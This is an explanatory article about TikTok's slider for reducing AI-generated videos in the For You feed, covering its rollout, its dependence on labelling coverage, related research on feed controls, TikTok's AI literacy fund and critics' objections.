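The control is a slider in Manage Topics, a menu TikTok launched in June 2025, according to Social Media Today. PhoneArena reported that American users got the menu first and that all its sliders start in the middle. The control has two levels in either direction, according to Preston's *TikTok is letting users control how much AI content they see*. According to Make Tech Easier's *Reduce AI Content in Your TikTok Feed Using the New Slider Tool*, users find it by opening their profile, tapping the menu in the top right corner and going through "Settings & privacy", "Content & display" and "Content preferences". The guide adds that the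 feed changes gradually.

Manage Topics affects only the For You feed, according to Lindsey Gamble's *TikTok's New 'Manage Topics' Feature Lets Users Fine-Tune Their For You Feed*. Someone who asks for less AI-generated content can still see a lot of it from the accounts they follow.

TikTok describes the slider as a way of tailoring what people see in the For You feed "rather than removing or replacing content in feeds entirely".

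The AI slider is an odd fit for the menu. The other categories, such as Dance or Food & Drinks, describe what a video is about, whereas this one describes how it was made. TikTok gives the example of people who want more AI-generated history videos, but the slider covers all AI-generated content, so moving it up might also bring more AI-generated cat videos. The algorithm would have to infer from what users watch that they prefer history.

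Pinterest's control, released shortly before TikTok's announcement, is more precise. Its "GenAI interests" setting lets users limit AI-generated images in specific categories such as beauty, art, fashion and home décor, according to TechRepublic's *New TikTok Features Let Users Decide How Much AI Fills Their Feed* (2025). It is less clear how thorough the setting is, because TechRepublic describes it as limiting AI images, while EMARKETER's *As genAI content increases, TikTok adds filter for AI-weary users* describes it as removing them from the feed.

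The social network Bluesky takes a third approach. Its users can filter out AI-generated content by subscribing to a labelling service run by an outside party, so they don't depend on the platform's judgement.

### Who has it

It is hard to establish where the slider is available. Milmo had reported in November 2025 that TikTok would test it for a few weeks before introducing it worldwide. Make Tech Easier told readers that the worldwide rollout was already under way, and advised anyone who couldn't see the slider to update the app and try again in a day or two.

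TikTok itself was more cautious, telling users in sub-Saharan Africa in March 2026 that it was "currently testing" the control. Its July 2026 announcement, which ChannelX's *TikTok expands AI literacy initiatives and joins C2PA Steering Committee* closely reproduces, still listed the control among the features being tested. The test had been expected to last a few weeks, but by then it had run for more than seven months. TikTok does not appear to have announced a full launch since, or published a list of countries.

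A joint venture has run the American app since January 2026, so TikTok's later statements may not apply in the United States. American users were the first to get Manage Topics, but it's uncertain whether their version includes the AI slider.

### What it probably misses

TikTok has not disclosed which signals the slider uses. Make Tech Easier writes that the slider reads Content Credentials and the invisible watermark, but TikTok's announcement describes both as ways to label content and does not connect them to the slider.

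The slider presumably misses any AI-generated content that TikTok fails to recognise. EMARKETER assumes the same and calls the filter "only as good as" TikTok's detection.

The slider could still affect some videos that TikTok doesn't label. A wrong label is public and annoys the creator, so TikTok presumably wants to be fairly sure before it adds one. A recommendation algorithm can act on weaker evidence. If a detection model puts the chance that a video is AI-generated at 60%, TikTok could leave the video unlabelled but show it less often to people who have asked for less AI-generated content. Whether TikTok does this is unknown.

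How much the slider reduces AI-generated content depends on how much of it TikTok recognises. Suppose that 20 of every 100 videos in someone's feed are AI-generated, and that the lowest setting cuts the ones TikTok has labelled by 80%. (Both numbers are invented.) If TikTok labels 42% of the AI-generated videos, or 8.4 of the 20, the slider removes 6.7 and leaves 13.3. In general, if *s* is the AI share of the feed, *c* the label coverage and *r* the cut in labelled videos, the remaining share is *s*(1 − *cr*), provided that human-made videos replace the ones removed.

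| Label coverage | AI-generated videos left per 100 | Share of those without a label |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 13.3 | 87% |
| 59% | 10.6 | 78% |
| 100% | 4.0 | 0% |

The first two coverage figures come from AI Forensics' first round in June 2025 and the upload test of September 2026. Neither is a platform-wide estimate. If the gaps were filled with the same mix of videos as the rest of the filtered feed, each result would be about a percentage point higher.

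If 42% of AI-generated videos are labelled, a user who sets the slider to show as little AI-generated content as possible gets rid of only a third of it. The share of AI-generated videos in the user's feed that have no label rises from 58% to 87%. This could make deception slightly easier, because someone who trusts the setting may be less suspicious of a realistic video without a label.

### How well it works in practice

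Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the slider. The closest study, by Kaplan and colleagues, tested two older ways of telling TikTok what not to show: skipping a video and marking it "Not Interested". Users find that button by long-pressing a video or opening the Share menu.

The researchers ran automated accounts on emulated Android phones and trained each one to receive videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting. They then copied an account's viewing history to several new accounts so they could try different reactions from the same starting point.

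In the first experiment, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". That last share was 84% lower than for accounts that kept watching, and not significantly different from the share for an account with no history of watching cooking videos. An explicit request can therefore work very well when TikTok recognises the topic, and the 80% cut in the example above is at least plausible.

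The effect didn't always last. After 200 videos, the researchers had some accounts stop objecting and start watching the topic again, and compared them with accounts that kept objecting. The accounts that stopped objecting got significantly more of the topic in 5 of 15 runs if they had used the button, and in 11 of 15 if they had only skipped. Northeastern University (2026), where the researchers work, reports that unwanted topics can reappear within minutes.

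A slider might hold up better, since users don't have to keep repeating the instruction. But TikTok hasn't explained how it weighs the setting against watch time, and the two conflict when a user asks for less AI-generated content but still watches those clips to the end.

The same copying method could be used to test the slider, with two accounts that have identical histories, one set to "see less" and the other left in the middle. Counting the AI-generated videos would be the difficult part. Kaplan and colleagues had ChatGPT sort videos by their captions, hashtags and similar text, which is enough to recognise a recipe but would miss an AI-generated video whose creator didn't mention AI. People would have to look at the videos themselves, as they did in the audits of TikTok's labels.

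### The literacy fund

People need some ability to judge the videos that get past both the labels and the slider, and TikTok's literacy fund is meant to teach it. The initial $2 million went to over 20 experts and organisations in more than a dozen markets, an average of less than $100,000 each.

In March 2026, TikTok named three African recipients. Mtoto News, a Kenyan media company for children and adolescents, makes videos that help young people use AI responsibly. Africa Check teaches audiences in Nigeria, South Africa and Kenya to identify deepfakes and AI-generated misinformation. The third, the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development, is a think tank that runs the fact-checking platform DUBAWA.

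TikTok expanded the programme on 10 July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). By then it had committed more than $4 million, and the experts' videos had drawn over 200 million views, according to ChannelX. TikTok has more than a billion users, so that is roughly one view for every five users over about eight months. The number of views doesn't show whether anyone got better at spotting AI-generated content, and TikTok published no results on that alongside the view count.

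The newer partners include the Raspberry Pi Foundation, a charity that teaches computing, and NoFiltr, an online-safety programme for young people. TikTok also published a guide it developed with Henry Ajder, a researcher known for work on deepfakes, and the National Association for Media Literacy Education, an American organisation. The guide consists of video overviews and explainers, according to *TikTok launches AI literacy measures* (Hutchinson, 2026).

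An in-app hub was due to follow within weeks. It teaches people who search TikTok for AI-related terms how to spot AI-generated content. Interspace Music's *TikTok Launches AI Literacy Hub, Joins C2PA at AI for Good Summit* lists South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya among the first markets. The hub will probably reach people who are already curious or suspicious. Someone who believes a fake video of a flood has no reason to search for "AI", and is more likely to come across one of the fund's videos, if the algorithm recommends it.

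### The case for choice, and its critics

TikTok's argument for a slider is that people disagree about AI-generated content. Jade Nester, the company's European director of public policy for safety and privacy, said in a Guardian report republished by K24 Digital that many users enjoy such content, from digital art to science explainers, and should be able to choose to see more or less of it.

Survey data give this some support. EMARKETER cites the research firm GWI, which found that 31% of TikTok users would like a piece of content less if it were AI-generated and 24% would like it more. TikTok would therefore displease one of these groups whether it removed all AI-generated content or did nothing. It also has a commercial reason to prefer giving users a choice over removing the content, since it offers its own AI tools.

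Silverman and Mantzarlis, who had found serious gaps in TikTok's labelling a month earlier, welcomed the slider as one of two developments that gave them rare hope about AI slop. They consider user control an essential part of platforms' responsibility for synthetic content. They also hoped that if enough people chose to see less slop, it would lose part of its audience and creators would have less reason to make it.

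That hope depends on how many people use the slider. Silverman and Mantzarlis themselves called such settings relatively hidden and expected only the most savvy users to find them. Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that few people adopt such controls.

The slider could also discourage the disclosure it probably relies on, unless TikTok gets better at catching unlabelled posts. Suppose a tenth of users chose the lowest setting and it cut labelled videos by 80%. A creator who labels honestly would lose about 8% of their views, while one who leaves the label off and escapes detection would lose none. Users who ask for more AI-generated content would offset some of the loss. Silverman and Mantzarlis similarly argued that AI filters need highly reliable detection and labelling.

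The most obvious complaint is that users can't switch AI-generated content off. TechRepublic warned people who dislike it not to celebrate too early, because they could only choose to see less of it. This is a fair objection for someone who wants none at all. TikTok's argument about differing tastes doesn't answer it, since letting one user see none wouldn't stop another from seeing more.

However, an off switch would achieve less than its supporters might expect. In the example with 42% coverage, hiding every labelled video would leave 11.6 AI-generated videos per 100, compared with 13.3 under the slider's 80% cut. Keeping that slider but raising coverage to 59% would leave 10.6. An off switch would also make wrong labels more harmful, since a mislabelled genuine recording would disappear from the feeds of everyone who used the switch.

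Tubefilter's *TikTok’s AI labels might not be effective* is more sceptical of the whole approach. It cites two 2025 studies in which AI labels did little to change how people engaged, or expected to engage, with posts. It also cites a finding by the video-editing company Kapwing that more than half of the posts TikTok recommends to new accounts are low-effort AI-generated videos. The article describes going beyond labels as sensible, but argues that literacy work may not achieve much while TikTok keeps making AI-generated videos easy and profitable to post.

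The evidence on labels is weaker than it looks, because a label can correct a false belief without changing whether someone likes or shares a video. If anything, it supports the slider, which works without viewers having to react to each label. The point about incentives is stronger, because TikTok's July announcement about helping people cope with AI-generated content ended with instructions for making more of it. One of the tools it promoted, AI Cast, creates clips starring digital avatars of users and their friends. If Kapwing's figure is roughly right, the earlier example is also too optimistic for new users. With half the feed AI-generated and 42% coverage, someone who asked for less would still see 33 AI-generated videos per 100.

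TikTok has responded in part by targeting some of the accounts that produce AI-generated content. In July 2026, it announced a spam detection test meant to stop these accounts from crowding out original creators. Biometric Update's *TikTok’s AI message blurs the line between creativity and security* describes this as a sign of slight concern from a company that promotes AI but risks being overwhelmed by it.

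The test targets the supply of videos, which neither the slider nor the literacy fund does directly. If TikTok removes a spam account, its videos disappear for everyone, including the many people who never open Manage Topics. Accounts may also be easier to judge than single clips, because an account that posts dozens of similar videos a day is easy to spot even if each video looks convincing.

But the test covers only topics where TikTok sees a risk to public trust or well-being, such as politics or medicine. An account that posts only AI-generated cats isn't covered, however many it uploads. TikTok said it removed more than 86 million fake accounts in the first three months of 2026, but that figure includes fake accounts of every kind and predates the test.
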